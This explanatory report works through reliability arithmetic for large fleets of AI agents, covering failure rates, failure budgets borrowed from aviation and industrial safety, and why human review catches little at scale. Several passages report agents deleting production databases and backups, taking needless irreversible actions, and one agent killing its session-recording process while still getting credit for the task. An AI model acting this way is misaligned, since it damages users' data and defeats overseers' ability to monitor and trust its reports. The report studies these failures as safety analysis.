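# Reliability requirements for large numbers of autonomous AI agents

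## Agents, failures and how reliability is counted

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by using tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or buying things. How reliable an agent has to be depends on its job, how many copies are running, and whether anyone is watching them.

Suppose a software developer gives a coding agent 20 tasks a day and watches it work. In one task out of 10,000, on average, the agent does something damaging, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's records. The developer should expect this about once in 500 working days, or roughly two years, and has a fair chance of cancelling the command in time. Then the developer's employer gives the same model a backlog of 10,000 tasks to work through overnight. The failure rate per task hasn't changed, but the company should now expect, on average, one damaging action by morning, while the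 developer is asleep and can't stop it.

In a larger version of this case, a fleet of 10,000 agents each carry out 50 tasks a day, with one harmful action in every 10,000 tasks. The rate is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic and doesn't come from a real product. A fleet of this size is ordinary by late 2026 standards.

### Agents, runs and unattended work

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as an error message, a web page or a reply to an email. Its model reasons over the observation, the goal and whatever it has stored in memory, then selects an action. The result of the action becomes the next observation. In *From Determinism to Delegation*, a position paper on software engineering with agents, Alenezi (2026) models the choice of action as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the agent's current state. Two agents with the same model and the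 same task can therefore do different things, and an agent that passed a test yesterday may fail it today. Alenezi concludes that correctness becomes statistical, so engineers have to ask how often the agent succeeds under realistic conditions and whether its failures are acceptable.

A run is one task that one agent carries out from start to finish. It is the natural unit for counting failures, so unless another unit is given, a failure rate means the share of runs in which a stated kind of failure occurs. Runs vary widely in length and are getting longer. The Next Web reported that among users of Codex, OpenAI's agent platform for coding and office work, requests for tasks estimated to take eight hours or more rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. A longer run contains more actions and so more chances for a harmful one, so an agent has to become safer per action to keep the same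 failure rate per run.

An agent acts unattended when no person would both see a harmful action and be able to stop it before it takes effect. This includes an agent whose log is read only the next morning, when it is too late to stop the action, and one whose supervisor has a stop button but also has forty windows open and will probably miss the action. A single run can be attended at some points and not at others. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announces wider access to the company's personal agents, gives an example in which an agent, unattended, notices that a television its owner bought has dropped in price and checks the shop's price-match policy. The agent then starts a refund request once the owner approves, so that step is attended.

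A run can be unattended even if a person intervenes in it. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI reported on in September 2026 required human intervention. A person who steps in at the third hour because the agent is stuck may have seen nothing of the first two. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, estimates that people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents at once. This is a guess in an essay calling for a ban on large swarms of agents, but if it is roughly right, the fleet of 10,000 would need more than a thousand full-time watchers.

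### Unfinished tasks and harmful actions

Agents fail in two ways. They may not finish the task, or they may take a harmful action, one that damages someone or something. Shopping shows the difference. It is the most common use of Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the average purchase through Muse is over $200. If a shopping agent fails to buy a washing machine, its owner loses a few minutes. If it buys the wrong one from a shop that takes no returns, or types the card number into a fraudulent site, its owner loses the money.

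If 5% of the example fleet's runs end unfinished, that is 25,000 runs a day, 500 times the number of harmful ones. A company could still run a decent business at that rate, because users try again or do the job themselves, and the most they lose is roughly what the task was worth to them, plus some time. The damage from a harmful action can far exceed the value of the task, it can fall on people who never chose to use an agent, and a second attempt does not undo it. The rate of harmful actions therefore determines the safety requirement, even when such actions are far rarer than unfinished runs.

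An agent can also complete its task and still cause harm. For example, an agent told to free up disk space may do so by deleting the backups, and a test that checks only for free space will record a success. A high completion score is therefore weak evidence of safety. In some jobs, though, failing to finish is enough to hurt someone, as when an agent has to pass dangerous laboratory results on to a doctor. For such an agent, the completion rate is also a measure of safety.

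The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, gives the fullest official explanation of why reliability matters more for agents than for chatbots. It defines reliability as the extent to which an AI system functions as its developer or user intended. A person can check a chatbot's text before using it, but an agent acts directly. The report says this autonomy "amplifies the importance of reliability" because a failure can cause harm before anyone can intervene. In one case it documents, an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to another company's tool, which caused harm without anyone believing a false answer or following bad advice.

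### Rates per action, per run and per agent-year

A failure rate means little without its unit. People who build agents often think about failures per action, users think about failures per task, and an insurer or regulator may care how often one agent fails in a year. Converting between these rates requires knowing how many actions a task takes and how many tasks an agent carries out in a year.

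If each action is harmful with probability *q*, and the *n* actions of a run fail independently of one another, the chance that a run contains at least one harmful action is

*r* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

When *nq* is much smaller than 1, the rate per run, *r*, is very nearly *nq*, the rate per action times the number of actions. The expected number of harmful runs per agent-year is *r* times the number of runs in the year. The conversion below is for the example fleet, assuming 20 actions per run and work every day of the year.

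| Unit | Harmful actions in the example fleet | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10,000, divided by 20 |
| Per run | 1 in 10,000 | assumed |
| Per agent-year | about 1.8 | 50 × 365 = 18,250 runs, divided by 10,000 |

The last figure is a frequency, not a probability, so it can be larger than 1. Each agent takes a harmful action once every 200 days on average. If its runs fail independently, it has about a one in six chance of going a year without any. The same agent can therefore look very safe or rather unsafe depending on which unit its maker advertises.

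Multiplying the failure rate by *n* is inaccurate when failures are common, as failures to finish usually are. Alenezi gives the example of a task with 20 steps, all of which have to succeed. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Multiplying the 5% failure rate by 20 would instead give a 100% chance of failure.

Alenezi calls the 36% an upper bound because errors are often correlated and can cascade. But for a fixed success rate per step, correlation raises the share of runs without errors, because the failed steps are concentrated in fewer runs. Harmful actions can cluster too. An agent that has misread its instructions may delete 20 files in a row, which counts as 20 harmful actions but only one harmful run, so the rate per run is lower than the rate per action would suggest. This is a good reason to measure failures per run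 directly instead of calculating them from single actions, though such a run does 20 times the damage of a run with one deletion.

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 99.9% of the time has three nines, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Each further nine cuts failures tenfold, so the scale makes it easier to see large improvements that look tiny as percentages. In general, the number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate, so 99.5% is about 2.3 nines.

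A safety claim such as "four nines" can't be checked unless it also states the unit and the type of failure. For harmful actions, the example fleet has four nines per run, more than five per action, and only a little over two per agent-day (counting the share of days on which a given agent does no harm). If 5% of its runs end unfinished, it has just over one nine for completing tasks.

A success rate is also an average, so it can hide most of what a user needs to know. Suppose two agents each process 95% of a company's invoices correctly. The first fails on one invoice in 20, more or less at random. The second processes every domestic invoice correctly but fails on every foreign one, and foreign invoices make up 5% of the total. At a branch office that handles only foreign invoices, the second agent's success rate would be zero. Retrying a failed invoice will often work with the first agent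 but never with the second. However, the company can send all foreign invoices to a clerk and trust the second agent with the rest. It can't do this with the first agent because it can't tell in advance which invoices that agent will get wrong.

Reliability depends on whether an agent works every time, on its user's real tasks and in real conditions, and on what happens when it fails. Alenezi similarly points out that a 94% success rate may be fine in one setting and unusable in another. The average success rate is least informative about rare harmful actions. An improvement from 94% to 97% halves the number of unfinished runs but could leave the rate of harmful runs unchanged at one in 10,000.

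### How many agents are in use

Public figures on the number of agents count several different things, and the largest ones count accounts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse since 8 September. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) describes the same figure as accounts. Many of these accounts are idle on any given day, since Zuckerberg said that a quarter of adopters used Muse daily, as Osmonbekov reported. Around the start of October, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* described internal data showing that over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and over 4 million used it in any way. A quarter of 10 million is still 2.5 million people a day. If each of them starts one run, Muse already carries out five times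 as many runs as the example fleet.

It is much less clear how many Dots, OpenAI's rival product, are in use. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without a prompt, within the accounts the user has connected. OpenAI launched them in September for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them to the $20 plan on 2 December, but *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) gives no count of users. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users across its personal and business plans, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026), but that is at most an upper limit on the number of people with access to Dots.

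The clearest count of agents at work comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how "on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents" solved a famous open problem about the equations of fluid motion. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. If the group had been at full size throughout, it would have done about 100 agent-years of work. Yet this was perhaps only 10,000 runs, all very long, while the example fleet would do 500,000 short ones every day. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, but OpenAI kept them isolated and monitored, so they had far fewer ways to do damage than a shopping agent with a credit card.

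Published figures on agent use inside AI companies mostly measure how much text the agents produce. Codex agents produced 99.8% of the output tokens (the word fragments in which models write) generated by OpenAI's own employees, compared with 63% at outside organisations and 16.5% among individual users, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median user in the company's research department generated 56 times as much output with Codex in June 2026 as in November 2025, while its lawyers generated 13 times as much. The Next Web points out that OpenAI supplied all of these statistics and has a product to sell. The statistics also cannot be converted into a number of runs, because the same token count could come from one agent working all night or a hundred working for five minutes.

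Most of this growth came after Bengio and colleagues published their assessment in February 2026. They wrote that agents could not yet plan and book travel, but by October Meta was offering Muse for booking travel. They also warned that agents built on the same model or using the same tools might fail together, though they said evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". Studies of older software and earlier forms of AI might help fill this gap, but Bengio and colleagues considered it unclear how far those results apply to agents built on language models.

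## From a failure rate to a number of failures

A company that knows its agents' failure rate still has to work out how many failures to expect. Three short formulas cover most of this calculation. They also show where it matters whether failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one run makes a failure in another no more or less likely.

### Three formulas

The expected number of failures, *E*, is the number of runs, *N*, times the failure rate per run, *r*:

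*E* = *N* × *r*

The example fleet does 500,000 runs a day, so at one harmful action in 10,000 runs its owner should expect 50 a day, or one about every 29 minutes if the agents work around the clock. In a year that makes 18,250. The developer with 20 runs a day should expect 0.002 a day, or one in 500 working days. (These are counts before any review, which would stop some of the harmful actions in time.)

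This formula holds even if failures are not independent, because the average number of failures is the same whether they are spread out or clustered. However, *r* must be the true average failure rate over the runs that the fleet will actually do, so a rate measured on short coding jobs is a poor guide to a month of tax returns.

The chance of at least one failure, *P*, does depend on independence. As with the actions in a run, all *N* runs avoid failure with probability (1 − *r*)ᴺ if they fail independently, so

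*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ

| Who does the runs | Runs | Expected harmful actions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, one day | 20 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Developer, 250 working days | 5,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Developer, 500 working days | 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Example fleet, one day | 500,000 | 50 | Practically 100% |

The 500 days are an average wait. The developer has a 50% chance of seeing the first harmful action by day 347, and a 37% chance of getting past day 500 without one. For the fleet, the chance that a given day passes without a harmful action is about 2 in 10²².

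*P* is most useful when the expected number is below about one and the aim is to avoid even a single failure. The expected number is a better measure of frequent failures. If the fleet's owner made the agents ten times more reliable, harmful actions would fall from 50 a day to five, but the chance of at least one in a day would only fall to 99.3%.

Agents that share a model are unlikely to fail independently. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools available to agents, also raises this problem. When failures cluster, days with no failures are more common than the formula predicts, and the worst days have many more failures.

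The third formula is for jobs in which each step needs the one before it, as when one agent writes a program, a second tests it and a third installs it. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *s*, the whole job succeeds with probability

*S* = *s*ⁿ

Alenezi's 20-step task, which succeeds 36% of the time, is one example. A chain of 100 runs would succeed 0.6% of the time if each run succeeded 95% of the time, 37% of the time at 99%, and 90% of the time at 99.9%. The formula is exact if *s* is the success rate of a step whose predecessors have all succeeded. Anyone who tests each step separately and multiplies the results assumes that the steps are independent.

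The second and third formulas are closely related, because a fleet that has to get through a year without one harmful action is in effect a chain of 182.5 million runs. But a failure in a chain spoils the whole job, while a failure in one of many separate jobs usually spoils only that job.

### Working backwards from a failure budget

A company can also start from the number of failures it is willing to accept. This number, for a given severity and period, is its failure budget, *B*. Dividing the budget by the number of runs gives the highest tolerable failure rate:

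*r* = *B* / *N*

Suppose the owner of the example fleet will accept one harmful action a year. The failure rate then has to be 1 in 182.5 million, or about 5.5 failures per billion runs. This is roughly 18,000 times lower than the fleet's actual rate, and means going from four nines of reliability to a little over eight. The developer does only 5,000 runs in a working year, so the same limit allows one failure in 5,000 runs, which is twice the agent's actual failure rate.

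A budget of one harmful action a year is also looser than it may sound, because it is an average. If failures are independent, a fleet that exactly meets it has a 63% chance of at least one harmful action in a given year and a 26% chance of two or more. An owner who wants to be 95% sure of a year with none has to reduce the expected number to about 0.05. That requires cutting the failure rate by another factor of 20, to fewer than three failures per ten billion runs.

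The acceptable failure rate per run is the failure budget divided by the number of runs, so growth offsets improvements in reliability. If the number of runs doubles and the budget stays the same, the agents have to fail half as often per run.

### How severity sets the budget

One failure a year would be too strict a budget for misaddressed internal emails and far too lenient for deleted hospital records, so a company needs a separate budget for each level of severity. Aviation has the most explicit system for setting these budgets. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, classifies failures by their effect and allows each class a maximum average probability per flight hour. The limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The last column applies them to the example fleet, assuming its agents run continuously,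 for a total of 87.6 million agent-hours a year.

| Class | Typical effect on people aboard | Limit per flight hour | Failures a year in the example fleet at the same hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | 87,600 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | 876 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few | About 1 in 10 million | 9 |
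| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | 0.09 |

The example fleet takes one harmful action about every 4,800 agent-hours. On the FAA's scale, that rate would be acceptable only if the harm were minor.

Each limit applies to a single failure condition, meaning a particular way for systems to fail with a particular effect, rather than to all failures together. The strictest limit dates from the 1960s, when British officials setting standards for Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. They concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Because it was impractical to analyse every hazard to prove that the total stayed below this figure, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure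 conditions and divided the allowed rate equally among them, which limited each to one in a billion flight hours.

Dividing a budget like this works even if the 100 events aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of them happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But the list of 100 has to be complete.

The FAA still uses the Concorde values, but it warns that they are not targets for the accident rate and that meeting them is not enough. A catastrophic failure must also be "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as not expected during the total operational life of all aircraft of that type. The hourly rate is thus a way to reach zero such failures across the whole fleet. In addition, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. An agent that can erase a company's only customer database with one command would break this rule, however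 reliable it was.

Other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that works continuously or is needed at least once a year, SIL 1 allows between one and ten dangerous failures per million hours. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between one and ten per billion hours. For a function needed less than once a year, the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed, from at most 1 in 10 at SIL 1 to at most 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4.

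To choose the level, engineers estimate how often a dangerous situation will arise and how bad the consequences could be. They compare this risk with what the authorities or the company will accept, and assign part of the necessary reduction to the safety function. If a dangerous situation arises once a year and the function fails one time in 200, an accident happens about once every 200 years.

A budget of one harmful action a year in the example fleet is about 11 per billion agent-hours, slightly too high a rate to meet SIL 4. Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate, though many railway signalling functions meet it. The comparison is loose because a SIL describes a narrow protective function rather than a general-purpose worker. Lundteigen notes that the failure probabilities leave out some kinds of failure, which is one reason the standard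 also sets requirements for design, software and working methods.

Researchers have started to draw up similar budgets for AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a company called RobotCorp. The total probability of harm without human malice must be below 1 in 20,000, with half of this budget assigned to mistakes and half to scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own goals. The equal split is a convenient starting point, as it was for Concorde, but it isn't evidence that the two are equally likely. The unit matters much more than the split, because 1 in 20,000 per run would allow the example fleet 25 harmful actions a day, while 1 in 20,000 per year for the whole fleet would mean one harmful year in 20,000.

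### Whether reliability keeps up with the stakes

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sees some truth in the idea that companies will get the reliability they need as they use agents for more important work, but he argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that this would happen too slowly. His main example is aviation. Airlines and passengers have a strong interest in safe flights, and about one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, a reliability of seven nines. Yet deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold.

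Barak gives two reasons why AI is harder. It is developing too fast for anyone to take 50 years, and it has no single outcome to track, like whether a plane landed safely in aviation. A general-purpose agent can go wrong in as many ways as the people whose work it does. This variety is also a problem for budgets like Concorde's, because nobody can list all of an agent's catastrophic failure conditions.

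The example fleet would need to cut its failure rate by a factor of about 18,000 to reach one harmful action a year. At aviation's historical pace of improvement, that would take more than a century. This is not a forecast, because AI developers can change a model much faster than an airline can replace its aircraft. Even if the fleet's agents were as reliable per run as airliners are per flight, they would still cause about 11 harmful actions a year.

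Barak returned to the subject in March 2026 in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. He wrote that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, including compliance with written specifications of their behaviour. But he judged that alignment was not improving enough to match the rising stakes, and that models were still far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses. He also called for work on monitoring and aligning systems with vast numbers of agents, because alignment research has traditionally studied one model in one conversation.

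Barak called the graphs "fake" because he drew them from intuition, and one reader objected that their vertical axes had no scale. If the scale is linear, the graph for alignment implies that fixed steps of progress can keep up with tenfold jumps in capability, which is hard to believe. If it is logarithmic, so that equal distances stand for equal factors, a gap that looks small on the page could be enormous. Barak replied that he had been vague on purpose but that some kind of logarithmic scale might make sense, in which the probability of error should fall by some factor *C* when capability rises tenfold. He added that society could narrow the gap by limiting the use of AI where the stakes are high or by investing more in safety, as happened in aviation.

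The objection is a good one, because without a scale the graph shows Barak's judgement that alignment is falling behind, but not by how much. The formula for expected failures can at least give *C* a value in simple cases. Suppose a tenfold rise in capability leads people to give agents ten times as many runs. Then *C* has to be 10 to keep the number of failures constant, and if *C* is 5, failures double. If the average failure also does ten times as much damage, because people trust better agents with more valuable things, *C* has to be 100 to keep the total damage constant.

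### When a constant rate is good enough

Someone who runs a large fleet could reply that all this counts the failures and ignores the benefits. If each run brings an average benefit *b*, and each failure does average harm *h*, the net benefit of the fleet is

*N* × (*b* − *r* × *h*)

The number of runs multiplies the whole expression but can't change its sign, so if one run is worth its risk, a billion runs are too. Suppose a run is worth $5 and a harmful action costs $10,000. The example fleet then produces $2.5 million of benefits a day and does $500,000 of damage. A fleet ten times larger does ten times the damage but also produces ten times the benefits, so its owner has no more reason to shut it down.

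People seem to reason this way about roads. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2025, or about 36,600 deaths. If Americans drove twice as far at the same death rate, twice as many would die, but few people would conclude that driving had become less acceptable. But traffic authorities don't treat the rate as good enough. It was down to 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates that deaths fell by 4.3% from a year earlier even though people drove 11.1 billion more miles. Roads are evidence that people will live with a large number of failures, but they don't show that people are content with a constant rate.

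Aviation officials decided that holding the accident rate constant was not enough. In the 1990s, US airlines had about 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures, a low rate that had been flat for two decades. The Gore Commission (1997), a White House panel on aviation safety, warned that accidents would multiply as traffic grew. It cited a Boeing projection that, at a constant rate, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. The commission called for a fivefold cut in the US rate within ten years. The GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, estimated that if the rate did not fall, fatal accidents in US commercial aviation could rise from six a year to nine by 2007.

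The industry made good progress but missed the target. By 2007 there was one fatal accident in about 4.5 million departures, compared with one in nearly 2 million ten years earlier, according to Arkansas Online (2007). The article reports a drop of about 65%, though its figures give slightly less than 60%. If traffic grew as the GAO had projected, the number of accidents still fell by about a third.

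A limit on the number of failures is strict only if it is set low. For private and other non-airline flying, officials set a goal of no more than 350 fatal accidents in 2007, instead of a target rate. There had already been just 354 in 1999, and the GAO criticised the goal as too easy.

The argument from benefits is sound when the harm from each failure is limited, reversible and compensated, and when failures are independent. The less these conditions hold, the weaker it becomes. Road traffic meets them only in part, since deaths are irreversible and some of the dead are pedestrians. But one crash kills a limited number of people and rarely causes another crash elsewhere, and insurance pays for part of the damage.

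Unbounded harm is easy to miss on a small scale. Suppose that one harmful action in 10,000 costs $1 billion instead of $10,000. This adds $10 to the average cost of a run, so runs now lose money on average. But the developer with 20 runs a day would see such an event only about once in 20,000 working years, and would reasonably believe that the agent was worth using. In the example fleet, one would happen about every 200 days. The formula still gives the right answer, but only if it includes a cost that no small user has ever seen.

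Reversibility is a particular problem for agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports an audit of agents' runs that found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible and none necessary for the task. Many happened late in a long run, when the agent cleared files or freed resources to keep going. One agent killed the process recording its session and still got credit for solving the task. A simple search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions, which also makes compensation harder, because people can't claim for damage they don't know about.

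When agents harm third parties, the people who bear the losses may not be the ones who benefit. The formula adds up gains and losses no matter who receives them. Someone who uses no agents, but whose personal data is held by hundreds of companies that do, faces more risk as the fleets grow and may get none of the benefit. The total could be positive for society and still leave this person worse off, unless those who gain actually compensate those who lose.

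One failure at a nuclear plant can harm many people far away, and an MIT study of nuclear power's future set a limit on the number of serious failures across the industry. The study considered an expansion of the world's nuclear capacity from 360 to 1,000 gigawatts by mid-century. *Nuclear Energy Economics and Policy Analysis* (2004), a set of slides on the findings, gives the safety standard as less than one serious release of radioactivity in 50 years from the whole industry. It estimates that US reactors suffer core damage once in 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a thousand one-gigawatt reactors would have about five such accidents in 50 years, which is 50,000 reactor-years of operation. Not every damaged core releases much radioactivity, but the study concluded that the expansion required a tenfold reduction in serious core accidents.

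Even modest, reversible harm stops being proportional to the number of runs when people can't repair it fast enough. Suppose a company's staff can repair 40 harmful actions a day. They can keep up with a fleet that causes 30, but one that causes 50 adds ten to the backlog every day, or 3,650 in a year, and victims wait longer and longer. The company could hire more staff, and if failures are independent it can predict how many it needs, since an average of 50 failures a day then means between about 36 and 64 on most days. But it can start 10,000 more agents in an afternoon, and training people to repair the harm they cause takes much longer. Until those people are trained, the number of failures that staff can repair in a day limits the size of the fleet, however favourable the average run is.

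## What human review removes, and why coverage falls

Human reviewers reduce the damage a company has to repair by catching harmful actions before they take effect. Review works well when a developer watches one agent, but it does very little for a large fleet, because a company can add agents much faster than it can add people to review their actions.

Review acts as a filter that removes some failures and lets the rest through. Its effect depends on coverage, *c*, which is the share of runs that a reviewer examines, and on the catch rate, *d*, which is the chance that a reviewer who examines a harmful run notices the problem and stops it. If reviewers pick runs at random, they stop a share *cd* of all failures, so the rate of failures that get through is

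*r* × (1 − *cd*)

Suppose the catch rate is 0.9. The developer with 20 runs a day checks all of them, so one harmful action gets through per 100,000 runs, or about one every 20 working years. The example fleet's owner employs 50 reviewers who each read 100 runs a day. Together they read 5,000 of the fleet's 500,000 daily runs, so coverage is 1%.

| | Developer | Example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a day | 20 | 500,000 |
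| Coverage | 100% | 1% |
| Harmful actions a day without review | 0.002 | 50 |
| Harmful actions a day that get through | 0.0002 | 49.55 |

The fleet does 25,000 times as many runs as the developer, but about 250,000 times as many harmful actions get through. The extra factor of ten comes from the loss of coverage, since the developer stops nine harmful actions in ten and the fleet's reviewers stop fewer than one in 100.

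If *m* reviewers each read *k* runs a day, coverage is *mk*/*N*. As long as there are more runs than they can read, the number of harmful actions that get through each day is

*rN* − *rdmk*

The second term is the number of harmful actions that reviewers stop, and it doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. Fifty reviewers stop 0.45 a day, whether the agents do 500,000 runs or five million.

Reading every run would take 5,000 reviewers, one for every two agents, and they would still miss five harmful actions a day. To meet a limit of one a year by review alone, reviewers would have to read practically every run and miss no more than about one harmful action in 18,000.

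### How many failures reviewers catch

Three experiments from 2026 suggest that a catch rate of 0.9 is optimistic. The largest, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), tested how people respond to permission requests from Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask before it runs a command. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

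The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been careless. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing approval prompts with an automated check. But Willison (2026), a developer who wanted independent confirmation of other claims in the announcement, accepted that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe.

People blocked a larger share of an agent's bad actions when it misbehaved more often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. Whether to block some of them was partly a matter of taste, since 30 participants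 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Defects are also hard to find by reading finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 programmers using an agent that sometimes wrote code with a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. In 79% of the cases they missed, the programmers rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five, so a company can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

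The table below applies each catch rate to the example fleet. It is only an illustration, because the failures in the experiments differ from one another and from those of a real fleet.

| Catch rate | Source | Harmful actions a day at full coverage | At 1% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Assumed | 5 | 49.6 |
| 60% | Yan | 20 | 49.7 |
| 39% | Dissanayake and colleagues | 30 | 49.8 |
| 14% | Anthropic | 43 | 49.9 |

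At full coverage, the catch rate determines whether human review is a useful safeguard or a nearly useless one. At 1% coverage the catch rate hardly matters, so training the reviewers better would waste money unless they also saw more of the harmful runs.

### Habit, rarity and long records

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfectly attentive person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. The planted commands are much better evidence. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

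Habit lowers coverage as well as the catch rate, so coverage can fall even when one person has one agent. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

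Harmful actions are also hard to catch because they are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on human attention, which has found that people watching for a signal miss more as the signal becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. People also check a machine less as it becomes more reliable. A reviewer who reads 100 runs a day from the example fleet would see a harmful one about once in 100 working days. By contrast, at least a third of the cases in the experiments by Yan and by Dissanayake and colleagues had something wrong with them.

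The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* seem to have lost their alertness within minutes. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

If reviewers catch a smaller share of harmful actions when those actions are rarer, the lower catch rate will partly offset improvements in the agents. Suppose the agents become ten times more reliable and the catch rate consequently falls from 0.9 to 0.5. With full coverage, the rate of harmful actions that get through only halves, from one in 100,000 runs to one in 200,000.

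Reviewers may also become less skilled. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this also applies to people who supervise agents. It adds that if developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired people accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

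Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect supervising agents to be harder, but their paper is a review and doesn't measure how far agent users lose their skills. Some users may already have adapted, since the experienced users in Anthropic's data may have stopped approving each action because they had found a better way to supervise.

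Longer runs make the problem worse because they leave longer records. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors in its detailed record of steps. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

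A fleet's reviewers don't have time to read carefully. A reviewer who checks 100 runs in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. The programmers who caught a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it spent 5.8. These times include getting the agent to write the code, but the code was a single function. If a typical run takes 10.8 minutes to review, the example fleet would need more reviewers than agents (over 11,000) to cover every run.

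### Reviewing before, during and after

A reviewer may notice a harmful action too late to prevent the harm. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how this changes as agents become more autonomous in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They collected 695 incidents from two public databases in which deployed systems failed the people who used or encountered them. In 453, a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In the other 242, the agent worked on its own between points of human involvement.

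Wang and colleagues identified 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred at both levels of autonomy but in different forms. For example, when a person was involved throughout, an undetected error was typically a finished document that looked right but wasn't. A more autonomous agent could carry the error into later work. One such agent wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and developers shipped more than 170 applications with the flaw.

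The contrast was greatest for failures that people could see but had no real chance to stop. Of 60 such incidents, 54 involved the more autonomous agents. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent exported 45,000 customer records because nobody had put an approval step between the request and the export.

These counts don't show how common each failure is, because journalists are more likely to report spectacular cases and the systems changed over the ten years the incidents span. But the direction makes sense, because a reviewer needs time to act, and a more autonomous agent does more between human checks.

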